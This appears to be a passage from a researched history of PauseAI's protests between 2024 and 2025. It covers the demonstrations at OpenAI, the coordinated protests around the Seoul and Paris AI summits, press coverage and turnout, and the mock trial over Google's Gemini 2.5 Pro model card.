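The press paid more attention to this protest than to the one at Meta. PauseAI lists six articles about it. Bloomberg's newsletter ran under the headline "AI protest at OpenAI HQ in San Francisco focuses on military work", and ReadWrite's headline was "Stop working with Pentagon: OpenAI staff face protests". Futurism wrote that protesters "swarm" the building and NewsBytes that they "surround" it, though only a few dozen people took part. Four of the six headlines mention the military or the Pentagon, and none mentions a pause. Elmore had expected the smaller request, about military work, to attract reporters and the larger one, for a pause, to be remembered, but anyone who read only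 the headlines would have learned just that some people objected to OpenAI's military work.

#### A dispute over the message

In describing OpenAI's military work, Elmore's press release had confused the company's usage policy with its charter, which sets out its mission. Breaking the charter would have been far more serious. Elmore said she was horrified when she noticed, and she spent hours correcting every copy she could find. She added a note to the event description and told the protesters' group chat, but she could not reach people who had only seen a flyer.

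Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, thought the corrected version was still misleading. It said that OpenAI had deleted a ban on military uses and then taken the Pentagon as a client, but omitted that the known work was on cybersecurity and veterans' suicides. He also argued that the policy covered only OpenAI's public services and would never have prevented a separate contract with the Pentagon. Elmore took this as an accusation of lying, which she rejected. She pointed out that the protest was already planned before the military story came out.

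Samin was right about the omission. A reader of the event page who didn't know the background would very likely have imagined weapons. But the protesters' complaint about trust did not depend on what the Pentagon was buying. OpenAI had removed a published restriction and said the change was for clarity, and people found out because a journalist noticed.

The protest did not get OpenAI to give up military clients. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited customers from automating high-stakes national security decisions "without human review", which implies that some national security use was allowed. In early 2026 the company agreed a new deal with the Pentagon, which drew a much bigger reaction. Landymore's *Against the Machine* described large numbers of ChatGPT users switching to Anthropic's Claude because Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access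 to its models. Protesters returned to OpenAI's San Francisco office and chalked slogans on the pavement while security guards policed the edge of the company's property (Local News Matters, 2026).

### Later protests, and Stop AI's blockades

PauseAI US protested in San Francisco again on 13 May 2024, as part of the coordinated protest before the Seoul summit. Its later record at company offices in the city is unclear. In November 2025, WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices* reported that people from Stop AI, No AGI and PauseAI had demonstrated outside several AI companies there over the previous couple of years, including OpenAI and Anthropic. WIRED did not report which group had protested at which company, or give any dates or numbers for PauseAI US. The group may well have held more protests than those described here, but the size of any others is unknown.

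Stop AI's protests are easier to trace because they led to arrests. The group's members wanted OpenAI shut down rather than paused. In February 2025 police arrested protesters for locking the front doors of the company's office in the Mission Bay district. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported three arrests for trespassing at a Saturday protest. The group had announced beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors.

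The confusion between the groups became a more serious problem for PauseAI US in November 2025. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after callers warned police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. Stop AI had just expelled him and had itself alerted the police. No attack followed. The same month, PauseAI US put out a statement to explain its connection to Kirchner, who had protested beside Elmore outside OpenAI in February 2024. PauseAI US acknowledged the joint protest, said it had never worked with Stop AI, and condemned threats of violence.

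The statement also describes how PauseAI US runs a protest. Organisers talk to the authorities and the building's security staff in advance. They check every sign and reject any that could suggest violence, even unintentionally, such as one with a picture of blood. One volunteer's job is to make sure nobody blocks the sidewalk.

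## Protests in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit, 13 May 2024

PauseAI held its second coordinated protest on Monday, 13 May 2024, eight days before the AI summit in Seoul opened. At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park six months earlier, governments had agreed that advanced AI carried serious risks and had agreed to meet again. PauseAI wanted the Seoul summit to produce a treaty, which the first summit had not done.

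PauseAI wanted to put pressure on the ministers who would attend the Seoul summit. According to DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024), it hoped to persuade them "to be the adults in the room" and to convince them that only they had the power to fix the problem. Meindertsma said in a press statement that the "22 people inside that room in Seoul" had to realise that they alone could stop the race.

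The people who met in person in Seoul were mostly ministers for science and digital policy, who could hardly commit their countries to a treaty without their heads of government. The heads of government had met by video link the day before. A small protest may therefore not have been enough, even though twenty-two people are easier to influence than a whole electorate.

In its notes on Seoul, PauseAI suggested requiring delegates to study AI safety before such a summit and then giving them a few days of lessons there. The Seoul summit lasted only two days, too short for the lessons alone. They would start with neural networks and work up to ideas such as instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate steps, like acquiring resources. The delegates would then negotiate a treaty. As precedents, PauseAI cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which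 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001 on long-lasting pollutants such as DDT. Those treaties restricted substances already in use, whereas PauseAI wanted governments to forbid systems that nobody had built yet.

The protesters' central demand was a pause in developing AI models more powerful than GPT-4, which was then just over a year old. PauseAI argued, as it had in Brussels a year before, that the pause had to be global. It also wanted the summit's main goal to be the creation of an international AI safety agency. DailyAI found this ironic because Sam Altman had called for one too.

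On an early version of its page for the protest, PauseAI largely repeated its October 2023 requests to policymakers, companies and the people invited to the summit. It added that scientists' average estimates of the chance that AI would destroy humanity ranged from 9% to 40%, and called that outcome "likely", though even the top of that range is below 50%.

Journalists described the demand in different ways. TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) presented it as a freeze that would end for companies that agreed to thorough safety testing. That is milder than PauseAI's actual demand, because a company could end the freeze by agreeing to tests it later failed.

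### Thirteen countries, fourteen cities

TIME reported protests in thirteen countries and named six of them: the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. DailyAI reported protests in fourteen cities, including New York, London, Sydney and São Paulo. An early version of PauseAI's page listed only San Francisco and Berlin, and shortly before the protests Joseph Miller was still advertising eight cities.

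New York and San Francisco are both in the United States, so 14 cities in 13 countries would mean exactly one city in each of the other twelve. A third American city would make the totals inconsistent, and there may have been one. *PauseAI Protest*, an event notice from the Oregon discussion group Portland Effective Altruism and Rationality, announced a march to Pioneer Square and an hour-long protest there. It is unclear whether the Portland protest took place, or whether PauseAI counted it. Both totals very probably came from PauseAI, since no reporter could have visited every site.

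Journalists described the scene in only two cities, London and San Francisco. The only evidence for protests in Sydney and São Paulo is DailyAI's list. That list also includes New York, and someone wrote two days later that they were sorry to have missed the protest there. A protest probably took place in Berlin, since the city was in the original plan and TIME named Germany. The Norwegian city is unknown, as are the seven countries that TIME did not name.

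About 20 people protested in London and perhaps a dozen in San Francisco. No turnout figure was found for New York, Sydney, São Paulo, Berlin or Portland. If all 14 cities had matched London's turnout, the total would have been about 280, but it was probably much lower because London and San Francisco were two of PauseAI's most established sites.

Brazil had opted out of the Seoul summit, so the protesters in São Paulo had no minister of their own to be a responsible voice there.

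### London

The London protesters stood outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. TIME's reporter counted "20 or so", and Wired's reporter counted about 20. Almost no earlier PauseAI protest has turnout evidence as good as these two matching counts.

The department was a good choice of target because it was co-hosting the ministers' meeting in Seoul with its South Korean counterpart, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. In 2023 PauseAI had protested at the Foreign Office about a meeting in New York and outside a fence at Bletchley. This time it protested at a department organising the event it wanted to change, early enough for the organisers to act.

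The protesters chanted "stop the race, it's not safe" and a call-and-response about whose future it was. Gideon Futerman, the Oxford student who had protested outside Altman's talk at University College London a year earlier, gave a speech. He told TIME that AI companies had shown they could not be trusted, through the way they treated their workers and "literally stealing" other people's work to train their models.

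Tara Steele, a freelance writer, said that demand for freelance work had fallen dramatically since ChatGPT came out. "I love writing personally," she told TIME, and she found the change sad. But she came mainly because she feared what future models might do. She said that prize-winning computer scientists and heads of AI companies had warned that the technology could be extremely dangerous, but that their warnings were not getting through to the public.

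Anthony Bailey held a sign that read "THE HUMAN RACE IS RUSSIAN ROULETTE". He accepted that new AI systems could bring benefits. But he worried that the systems people could most easily lose control of would also be among the most profitable, so companies would naturally build them unless someone persuaded them of the danger.

PauseAI's demand would address some of these complaints better than others. It fits Bailey's best, because a pause imposed on every company would remove the incentive he described. It would do much less for Steele's income, because ChatGPT, which had already cut into her work, would keep running, and it would not pay anyone for work used in training. Futerman cited these present harms to argue that companies that behaved badly with small things should not be trusted with larger ones. This is a reasonable way to connect present harms to PauseAI's demand, although someone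 who came only because of lost work might be disappointed by the treaty the group wanted.

TIME devoted much of its article to the case for worrying about AI. It reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of deep learning, believed that AI could cause human extinction. The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, thought people were exploiting fear of the technology. TIME also quoted a report commissioned by the US government that compared the rise of advanced AI with the introduction of nuclear weapons. A protest of 20 people had given the magazine an occasion to repeat the warnings that Steele wanted the public to hear.

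### San Francisco, on the day of GPT-4o

In San Francisco, PauseAI returned to OpenAI's headquarters. While the protesters stood outside on Monday morning, OpenAI was presenting a new model, GPT-4o, in a live broadcast. The model could hold a spoken conversation and read a person's mood from their face, and OpenAI was making it free to all users. PauseAI had chosen the date because of the summit, so the overlap with the launch was a coincidence.

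It is unclear whether PauseAI's proposed pause would have covered GPT-4o. DailyAI called the model more powerful than GPT-4. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said it had "GPT-4 level intelligence" and was much faster, which would put it right at PauseAI's threshold. A treaty would need a way to measure a model's power that did not depend on the company's own description.

KQED, the city's public broadcaster, put the turnout at "about a dozen". Phan (2024), *OpenAI launches new AI model GPT-4o, a conversational digital personal assistant*, reported "dozens of demonstrators" for the television station ABC7. The two figures conflict, unless people came and went and the outlets counted at different times. KQED's figure is more credible because it is more specific and comes from a story about the protest, whereas Phan was reporting on the new model and gave the protesters only a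 few lines. The picture with KQED's story is a stock image of OpenAI's logo, so it can't be used to check the count.

If KQED was right, fewer people came to this protest than to the San Francisco protests of October 2023 and February 2024. The timing may explain some of the fall, since the October protest was on a Saturday and the February one began at 4:30 in the afternoon, while this one was on a Monday morning.

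The placards were aimed at OpenAI's staff. One read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience" and another "When in doubt, pause". Within days, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, both announced that they were leaving. Neither is known to have mentioned the protest, and people in such senior positions rarely decide to resign so quickly. Still, by the end of the week the protesters had evidence that people inside OpenAI shared their worry.

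Liron Shapira, PauseAI's spokesperson that day, told Phan, "We are not anti-technology," and said he loved how useful GPT could be. He told KQED that PauseAI was not asking to pause more routine AI products, but that AI was only a few steps from exceeding human intelligence and nobody knew how to control such AI. He hoped that regulators in Seoul would set a precedent that companies should not have the right to release ever more advanced AI on their own authority.

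The launch probably helped PauseAI get into the local news but also limited the coverage it received. KQED built its story on the contrast between the launch and the protest, and explained the summit, PauseAI's demand and the reasons for it. ABC7 mostly covered what GPT-4o could do, including tell a bedtime story, and only briefly mentioned the protesters' dissent.

### How far to go, and with whom

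Wired focused more on a disagreement among the protesters about tactics. Members had been discussing on PauseAI's Discord server whether to move to more disruptive protests, such as sit-ins at AI companies or chaining themselves to the doors. Some thought the danger justified such protests. Meindertsma answered that they were not justified at that point and that he hoped they never would be. He also told Wired that he did not see himself as the person to lead a movement that broke the law.

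His answer was consistent with PauseAI's rule against breaking the law. But it was partly about timing and partly about himself, and neither part would satisfy someone who thought time was running out. PauseAI kept its rule and lost some of its most committed people, including the founders of Stop AI. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* covered a later arrest of one of those founders, Guido Reichstadter, for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

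A second disagreement, over whom to protest alongside, mattered more for turnout. Miller had set out his case for the protests shortly before 13 May. He thought AI was an easier cause than climate change because campaigners were only asking governments to ban something that did not exist yet, and hardly anyone outside the industry would feel they were giving anything up. He also thought protesting required no new ideas or permission. He did not expect much from the protests at their current size, but he expected ordinary people to suddenly realize that AI threatened their jobs, and he wanted a movement to be ready for them when they did.

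His model was the American sugar lobby. He quoted a politician who had made a rude joke to a sugar lobbyist and then spent five weeks taking calls from constituents who made pumps, boxes or other parts for the industry. PauseAI lacked supporters like these, who lived in the politician's district and had their livelihoods at stake. Most of the people at its protests had come because of an argument about the future.

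One reader replied that activism has a poor record on complicated technical questions. The reader argued that environmentalists had the science largely on their side and still did harm by opposing nuclear power, and that quiet experts inside governments and think tanks had achieved more on nuclear strategy than crowds had. The reader also warned that the people a movement attracts will later decide what it does, so PauseAI's founders could lose control of theirs.

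Miller called this probably the best argument against PauseAI. He answered by citing the abolitionists, the suffragettes and the civil rights movement, and said that leaving AI on its present course was riskier than a clumsy movement. He wrote that most people care more about their jobs than about extinction, so a protest that admits only the well informed will always be small. He was prepared to march with artists who had lost work to AI, as long as PauseAI's leaders were honest that their own main concern was extinction. He conceded that a big movement that misunderstood the problem could end in disaster, but he thought "pause" was a simple enough demand to survive being misunderstood.

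The historical examples do not settle the question, because each side chose movements that supported its view. Miller's point about size is harder to answer. Another reader had gone to the protest at Meta in 2023 and was still unsure whether that had been a good decision. He said he might attend others if the protesters did not complain much about jobs or copyright. In London, Steele had talked about jobs and Futerman about copyright, so meeting his condition would have meant leaving out at least part of what two of the 20 protesters there came to say.

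Miller's own views were also less strict than PauseAI's official demand to stop at GPT-4. He guessed that the chance of extinction from GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, was about 1 in 10,000, and said he would accept that risk in return for the benefits and pause afterwards. Another reader put the risk at around 1%, a hundred times higher, and thought it unacceptable.

### What Seoul produced

The best-known result of the summit on 21 and 22 May was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu AI. The UK government called the agreement a "historic first" on its *AI Seoul Summit 2024* page. The summit did not lead to a pause, a treaty or an international agency.

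Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would decide what level of severe risk was intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. Each was to publish a safety framework covering these points by the next summit, in France. The companies also promised to disclose how they were carrying out the commitments, except where this would create risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in testing their models. A year later, PauseAI UK accused Google of breaking its promises.

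One of the commitments, a conditional promise to pause, comes close to PauseAI's demand. The companies promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risks below the threshold. But each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it, and it faces no penalty for getting either wrong. PauseAI wanted governments to make that decision and training to stop until someone could show it was safe to go on, whereas the commitments let a company continue training until it finds a reason to stop.

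In a smaller agreement, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed the importance of working together. CSIS considered this one of the summit's real achievements because it joined the new government AI safety institutes into a network. A global pause would need China more than almost any other country, but China did not sign the statement, and the hosts had invited it only to the ministers' meeting.

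The Future of Life Institute (2024), whose open letter had given PauseAI its name, made a much more modest request than PauseAI did. The day before the summit, it published its key recommendation that the safety institutes formalise their cooperation and appoint a coordinator, as a step towards an international agency. Governments largely agreed to formalise cooperation, but they were already preparing to do so, which makes this weak evidence of the institute's influence. The comparison does show that PauseAI's demand was far from anything governments were considering.

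The summits were also moving away from safety, PauseAI's subject. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, opened the Seoul summit by welcoming a wider discussion that included innovation and inclusivity. Attendance was lower than at Bletchley, and French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at the next meeting.

No minister, delegate or summit organiser is known to have responded to the protests of 13 May. TIME quoted no one from the department outside which the London protesters stood. OpenAI did not reply to KQED's request for comment.

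## Protests around the Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

PauseAI held its third coordinated protest around the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It mostly asked governments not to drop the subject of safety, whereas before the Seoul summit it had asked them to do much more about it.

### From safety to "action"

France co-chaired the meeting with India and called it the AI Action Summit. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, "action" meant getting people and businesses to adopt AI. The main themes were innovation and investment, culture, the environment, and access to AI for poorer countries. President Emmanuel Macron told French regional newspapers that "we should not be afraid of innovation," according to Arab News' *Paris AI summit pits innovation ambitions against job loss fears* (2025). France brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas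 Britain had capped attendance at the first summit, in Bletchley Park, at 100.

The official agenda had five topics: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. PauseAI complained in *Next International Protest*, the page announcing the protests, that this left "very little time" for safety. Its Australian chapter said the organisers had "succumbed to lobbying pressures", but did not say whose. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, criticised the programme for including no follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

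PauseAI asked the organisers and delegates to make safety the focus of the summit. It wanted them to work together on treaties to reduce "serious and existential risks", plan international bodies to enforce those treaties, and share what each country had learned about protecting people. It did not ask them for a pause, so a delegate could have agreed to every request without supporting a halt to training. The page mentioned a pause only further down, in a description of PauseAI itself. PauseAI also asked for a focus on safety in a petition. *Thanks for supporting our petition that AI-safety should be the focus* (Vinje, 2025), an update published on 4 February, directed people who had signed the petition to the protests.

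The press gave the pause more prominence. Swan (2025) reported in *'Most Dangerous Technology Ever'*, an article for the Melbourne newspaper The Age, that the protesters were demanding a treaty to stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. PauseAI's own page set the limit at "the most advanced AI". The two limits had been nearly the same in 2023, but by February 2025 companies had released several models stronger than GPT-4, so the limit given in The Age would have banned training more models like those already in use.

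### Eighteen cities on a list

PauseAI announced protests in 18 cities in 16 countries between 7 and 11 February, up from 14 cities in 13 countries in May 2024. Three of the cities were in Norway (Oslo, Kristiansand and Trondheim) and three in central Africa (Kinshasa, Brazzaville and N'Djaména). The others were Paris, London, Berlin, Brussels, Prague, Stockholm, Copenhagen, Zürich, Milan, New York, Melbourne and Victoria in Canada. PauseAI had yet to arrange the details of the Zürich and Milan protests.

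San Francisco did not take part, although it had joined both earlier coordinated protests. This may be because PauseAI US was planning its own protests in several American metropolitan areas for 28 February, more than two weeks after the summit.

The total of 18 cities refers to planned protests. The organisers in New York and Stockholm both announced "17 other PauseAI protests". Adding their own protest gives the same total of 18, which includes Zürich and Milan.

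London is the only city where a newspaper reported on a protest after it happened. The Melbourne protest very probably took place, since Swan gave its time and place the day before and quoted two of its organisers. The Brazzaville protest probably went ahead too, since a named host had booked a date and place and more than a dozen people had registered. Organisers in New York, Berlin, Stockholm, Copenhagen and Victoria published detailed plans, but there are no known reports of what happened on the day. For the other ten cities, including Paris, the best evidence is PauseAI's list.

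PauseAI's later account does not quite match the list. On its *About Us* page, PauseAI described the February protests as larger than those of May 2024 and as "adding Kenya and DRC to the mix". The list had no Kenyan city, but PauseAI was still inviting people to add their own cities and now has a Kenyan chapter, so volunteers there may have organised something late. The list did include Kinshasa, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But the African protest with the best evidence was across the river in Brazzaville, the capital of the Republic of the Congo, a country missing from PauseAI's later account. PauseAI may have confused the two countries.

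#### Paris

It is surprising that there is no record of a protest in Paris, since the summit delegates were there. PauseAI's French branch, Pause IA, had planned a day-long conference for 8 or 9 February. In Pause IA's *Presentation Document*, Maxime Fournes and Gilles Bréda sought partners for the event and hoped for more than 200 participants. They wanted researchers, officials and journalists to discuss ways of governing AI, including a draft treaty. They had not yet settled on a date or an auditorium, and it is unclear whether the conference took place.

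Other groups also opposed the summit. On 7 February, students from a Parisian "anti-industrial" assembly blocked a university building to get classes cancelled and start a debate about AI, according to the assembly's press release (AGAIP, 2025). They also called a rally for 9 February at the Grand Palais, where the summit was to meet. Trade unions held what VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) described as a "counter-summit". The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net had launched a coalition called Hiatus to resist the spread of AI, according to the group's *AI Action Summit*.

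These groups were mostly worried about AI's existing effects on work, public services and society. Opponents of the summit therefore had several protests to choose from, and PauseAI's focus on future systems was a minority concern even among them.

### About 20, 13, and 16 or 17

Around 20 people met in Parliament Square, London, on Sunday, 9 February, according to Jones's report in the local paper Westminster Extra, *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*. This is the only press count for any of the February protests. Jones did not make clear whether the paper had counted the protesters or asked the organisers, and the story appeared five days after the protest, so the count is somewhat weaker evidence than reporters' two matching counts of about 20 in May 2024. If it is right, PauseAI's London turnout had not grown in nine months.

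The event page for the Melbourne protest, PauseAI Australia's *AI Safety Protest, Melbourne, Australia (by PauseAI)*, shows "13 Went". This is almost certainly the number of people who signed up, not the number who attended. The day before the protest, the organisers told Swan that a dozen people had registered and that they hoped for more. One more registration would make 13, and the event site seems to change the wording once the date has passed. A second listing, on another website, showed nobody going and one "maybe".

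The Brazzaville figure supports this reading. Adeline Mianguila's page, *Manifestation Sur L'intelligence Artificielle À Brazzaville Par Rapport Avec Le Sommet D'action*, invited people to a stadium in the city in February and afterwards showed that 17 "went". A copy from months later shows 16. A drop after the event makes sense if the page counts registrations rather than attendance, since a registration can disappear when, for instance, someone deletes an account.

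No figures are available for New York, Berlin, Copenhagen, Stockholm, Victoria, Kinshasa or N'Djaména. The three known figures add up to about 50 people, including 30 who had only said they would come. PauseAI announced protests in more cities than in May 2024, so its description of a larger protest is fair as a description of the plan, but it is unknown whether more people took part.

### Protesting with very few people

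Plans varied widely between cities, and several would have worked with only five people. In Victoria, the *International Paris AI Summit Protest (Victoria, Canada)* was to begin at 3 pm with an information session by a fountain, with brochures, pizza and materials for making signs. At 4 pm everyone would pose for a group photograph, which was the entire protest against the summit. This makes sense for a small group far from Paris, since the picture could reach people who would never walk past the fountain.

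At twilight the same organisers held a "Vigil for Our Shared Future", with a short speech followed by candlelit silence. A bell would ring after 5, 10, 30 and 60 minutes to let people leave when they wanted. Silence suits a small group better than chanting, which can sound thin with only a dozen people. The organisers welcomed anyone who feared war, climate disaster, capitalism, communism, asteroids or aliens, as well as AI, and asked only that nobody criticise anyone else's fears. This probably made it easier to attract people, but a passer-by could not have told what the group wanted from the delegates in Paris. Even an accurate attendance count would not show how many people in Victoria were worried about AI.

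PauseAI NYC invited people to protest at the Puck Building in Manhattan on the Sunday before the summit and on the Monday and Tuesday while it was in session. Each day had its own sign-up page. *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)* and the Tuesday page are the same apart from the day. Holding the protest over three days meant that more people could find a time that suited them and that somebody might be outside when news came from Paris, but it also risked spreading a small crowd too thinly.

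In Copenhagen, the organiser promised a printed sign for everyone who replied to the invitation and a restaurant dinner after the protest, paid for by the Danish chapter. He said there would probably be hot drinks too. He also planned to invite a documentary maker he knew to record the protest. That was sensible, because a group this size can't count on a journalist coming, and there is almost no record of a small protest unless someone makes one.

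Groups in London and Melbourne held more conventional rallies at the weekend, when volunteers with jobs could come but few officials would be around. The Melbourne protesters met on a Saturday afternoon on the lawn outside the State Library, where they could expect passers-by. In May 2024, the London group had protested on a Monday at the department co-hosting that month's summit.

The organisers' messages also varied. In New York and Stockholm they led with present dangers, such as fake news, deepfakes and discrimination. PauseAI's *International Paris AI Summit Protest for AI Safety (Stockholm, Sweden)* page then listed near-future dangers, with "total human annihilation" after mind-reading. Jacobsen, in *AI-Safety Protest Berlin*, asked all nations for treaties and did not mention a pause. Mianguila wanted strict rules on using AI in the Republic of the Congo and an immediate suspension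 of AI development. PauseAI's own demand was narrower, covering only the most powerful systems.

Protesters in New York and Stockholm also reused the May 2024 appeal to "the few influential individuals" at the summit to be "the adults in the room" and vote for AI safety. The appeal suited the Paris summit less well than the Seoul one, because more than a thousand people attended in Paris and they did not vote. The summit's main result was a statement for governments to sign.

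### Two newspaper stories

Only two news stories about the protests are known. Swan's appeared on 7 February, before any protest he mentioned had taken place, and also ran in a sister paper, The Sydney Morning Herald, as *'Most Dangerous Technology Ever'* (2025). Jones's was a short item in a London weekly. In May 2024, TIME and Wired had both sent reporters to a London protest of the same size, and TIME's headline included "Protesters Around the World".

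No French-language report of a PauseAI protest has been found, from Paris or from Brazzaville and Kinshasa, where French is an official language. In one version of its press list, PauseAI marked only the Westminster Extra story as coverage of the February protests, and left out The Age. It also listed a 2025 interview with Meindertsma in the Belgian outlet Doorbraak, but did not connect it with the protests. In a newer version, PauseAI labelled nothing as coverage of the February 2025 protests, though it still labelled several articles as coverage of the protest at OpenAI a year earlier.

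The summit probably accounts for much of the difference. The 2024 protests came eight days before the Seoul summit, when there was little other news about it. The February 2025 protests took place in the days around the Paris summit and competed with it for the same reporters. *AI Action Summit* (Coste, 2025), a digest of the English-language press for French students, opened with the American and British refusal to sign the declaration and then turned to a combative speech by the American vice president, JD Vance. A coordinated protest by PauseAI was also no longer new.

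The Age gave the protesters a good deal of space. Meindertsma told Swan that people find it hard to be alarmed by invisible, abstract dangers, and that leaders should act even on a "small chance" of things going very wrong. Mark Brown, who helped organise the Melbourne protest, said anyone without a plan for facing a system smarter than their own species was "going to have a problem".

Michael Huang, who had organised PauseAI's first Melbourne protest in 2023, told Swan he wanted global rules and more research into whether general AI could be made safe. If it couldn't, he said, "then we need a global moratorium". PauseAI wants the pause to come first. Huang may have been simplifying for a newspaper, but readers of The Age would have seen a milder demand than the one on PauseAI's website.

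### What Paris decided

The summit ended with the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), a short statement on making AI sustainable and open to everyone. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed it, compared with 29 at Bletchley. They agreed to launch a platform for public interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. France separately announced investments of more than €109 billion.

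According to Knott's university lecture slides, *Paris AI Summit summary*, the declaration contains nothing concrete about AI risks or safety. It also does not mention the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that governments commissioned at Bletchley and Yoshua Bengio's team published shortly before the summit. PauseAI had asked for work on treaties and for bodies to enforce them, but got neither.

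The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. The Americans reportedly disliked its references to inclusivity and the environment and its emphasis on multilateral cooperation. Vance also warned Europe that hasty laws could kill AI. A British spokesperson said that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security.

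There is no sign that the British government had PauseAI's protesters in mind, although its reason sounds a little like their complaint and 20 of them had stood in Parliament Square two days earlier asking Britain to lead. Joseph Miller had told Jones that he expected leadership from Britain especially because its AI safety institute was the biggest in the world. Within days of the summit, the government replaced "safety" with "security" in the institute's name. Neither Keir Starmer, the prime minister, nor Ed Husic, the Australian minister responsible for AI, had gone to Paris, although Australia sent senior officials.

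Others shared PauseAI's disappointment with the summit. The Future of Life Institute, which had urged countries not to sign the declaration, concluded that the summit had put national investment ahead of global governance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity". Both had far better access to the delegates than a volunteer in Parliament Square, but they did not get safety back to the centre of the agenda either. It is therefore hard to blame the outcome on the size of the protests, especially as the governments with the most influence over the summit had already decided to compete.

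No organiser or delegate is known to have acknowledged the protests. CSIS described around 100 side events, several of them about losing control of advanced AI, but did not mention PauseAI. It also reported that some European officials, frustrated by the lack of results, were considering asking for the summits to end. PauseAI had timed all three of its coordinated protests to the summits.

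## The mock trial outside Google DeepMind in London, 30 June 2025

PauseAI's next large protest was on Monday, 30 June 2025, when PauseAI UK staged a mock trial of Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops the Gemini AI models, outside its London offices. The protesters accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Google had made these voluntary promises on testing and transparency at a summit in Seoul a year earlier.

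### The missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model that anyone could use for free. PauseAI's timeline *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* describes it as arguably the most capable model any company had released by then. Google did not publish a model card with it.

Journalists raised the problem well before PauseAI protested about it. Within days of the release, *Google breaks its promises*, in the newsletter Transformer, called it "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and pointed out that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their own models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and Google was advertising a better model than theirs. Without a model card, nobody outside the company could tell whether Google's model carried the same risk,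 or whether Google had checked.

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that more documentation was "forthcoming". The next day, according to PauseAI's timeline, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental".

Fortune also asked whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had tested the model. Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models to evaluate, so it could presumably have answered yes or no. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on 9 April, in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that the spokesperson's statement did not address the question.

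Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Much of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compared the model's performance with that of its rivals in mathematics, coding and other subjects. On safety, Google gave five scores from its own automated tests, each comparing the model with an older Gemini. It described the main safety limitations as "over-refusals and tone", meaning that the model sometimes refused harmless requests and could still sound preachy. Google said it had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results, and it mentioned no outside testers.

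Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager". He wrote on X that Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, or might have a new policy of withholding the results until every user had the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported his criticism and Google's reply that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

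According to PauseAI, Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to the card on 28 April. In the 9 May version, the phrase appears in a passage about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google did not name the testers there and reported only the results of its own tests.

The May card was 17 pages long and included the results on dangerous capabilities that Google had left out in April. Google concluded that the model did not reach any level at which it would pose a significant risk of severe harm. But the model had passed an early-warning threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks, and Google was responding with more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. People had been using the model for more than three weeks before Google disclosed this.

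### Which promises Google broke

Google defended itself partly by citing its publishing schedule. It planned to release one detailed technical report for each family of models once the family was generally available, and a shorter model card in the meantime. It had also told Fortune that it tested the model before release, and nobody has shown otherwise.

The claim that the release was only experimental is harder to accept. In the May card, Google said in a footnote that the model it had called "Preview" in April was the one it now called "Experimental (03-25)". So the model it documented in April was the one the public had been using since March. The Seoul commitments also define a frontier model by its abilities and make no exception for experiments. However, they require companies to assess a model before "deploying" it and do not define that word, so Google could argue that it had not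 yet deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the public could already use it.

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the first commitment, on assessing risks before deployment, companies should also consider evaluations by outsiders "as appropriate". PauseAI concluded that Google had violated the spirit of this commitment by publishing its first report late and not mentioning external testing. The evidence supports at most that conclusion, and perhaps a slightly weaker one, because the commitment is about assessing risks and doesn't require a company to publish anything.

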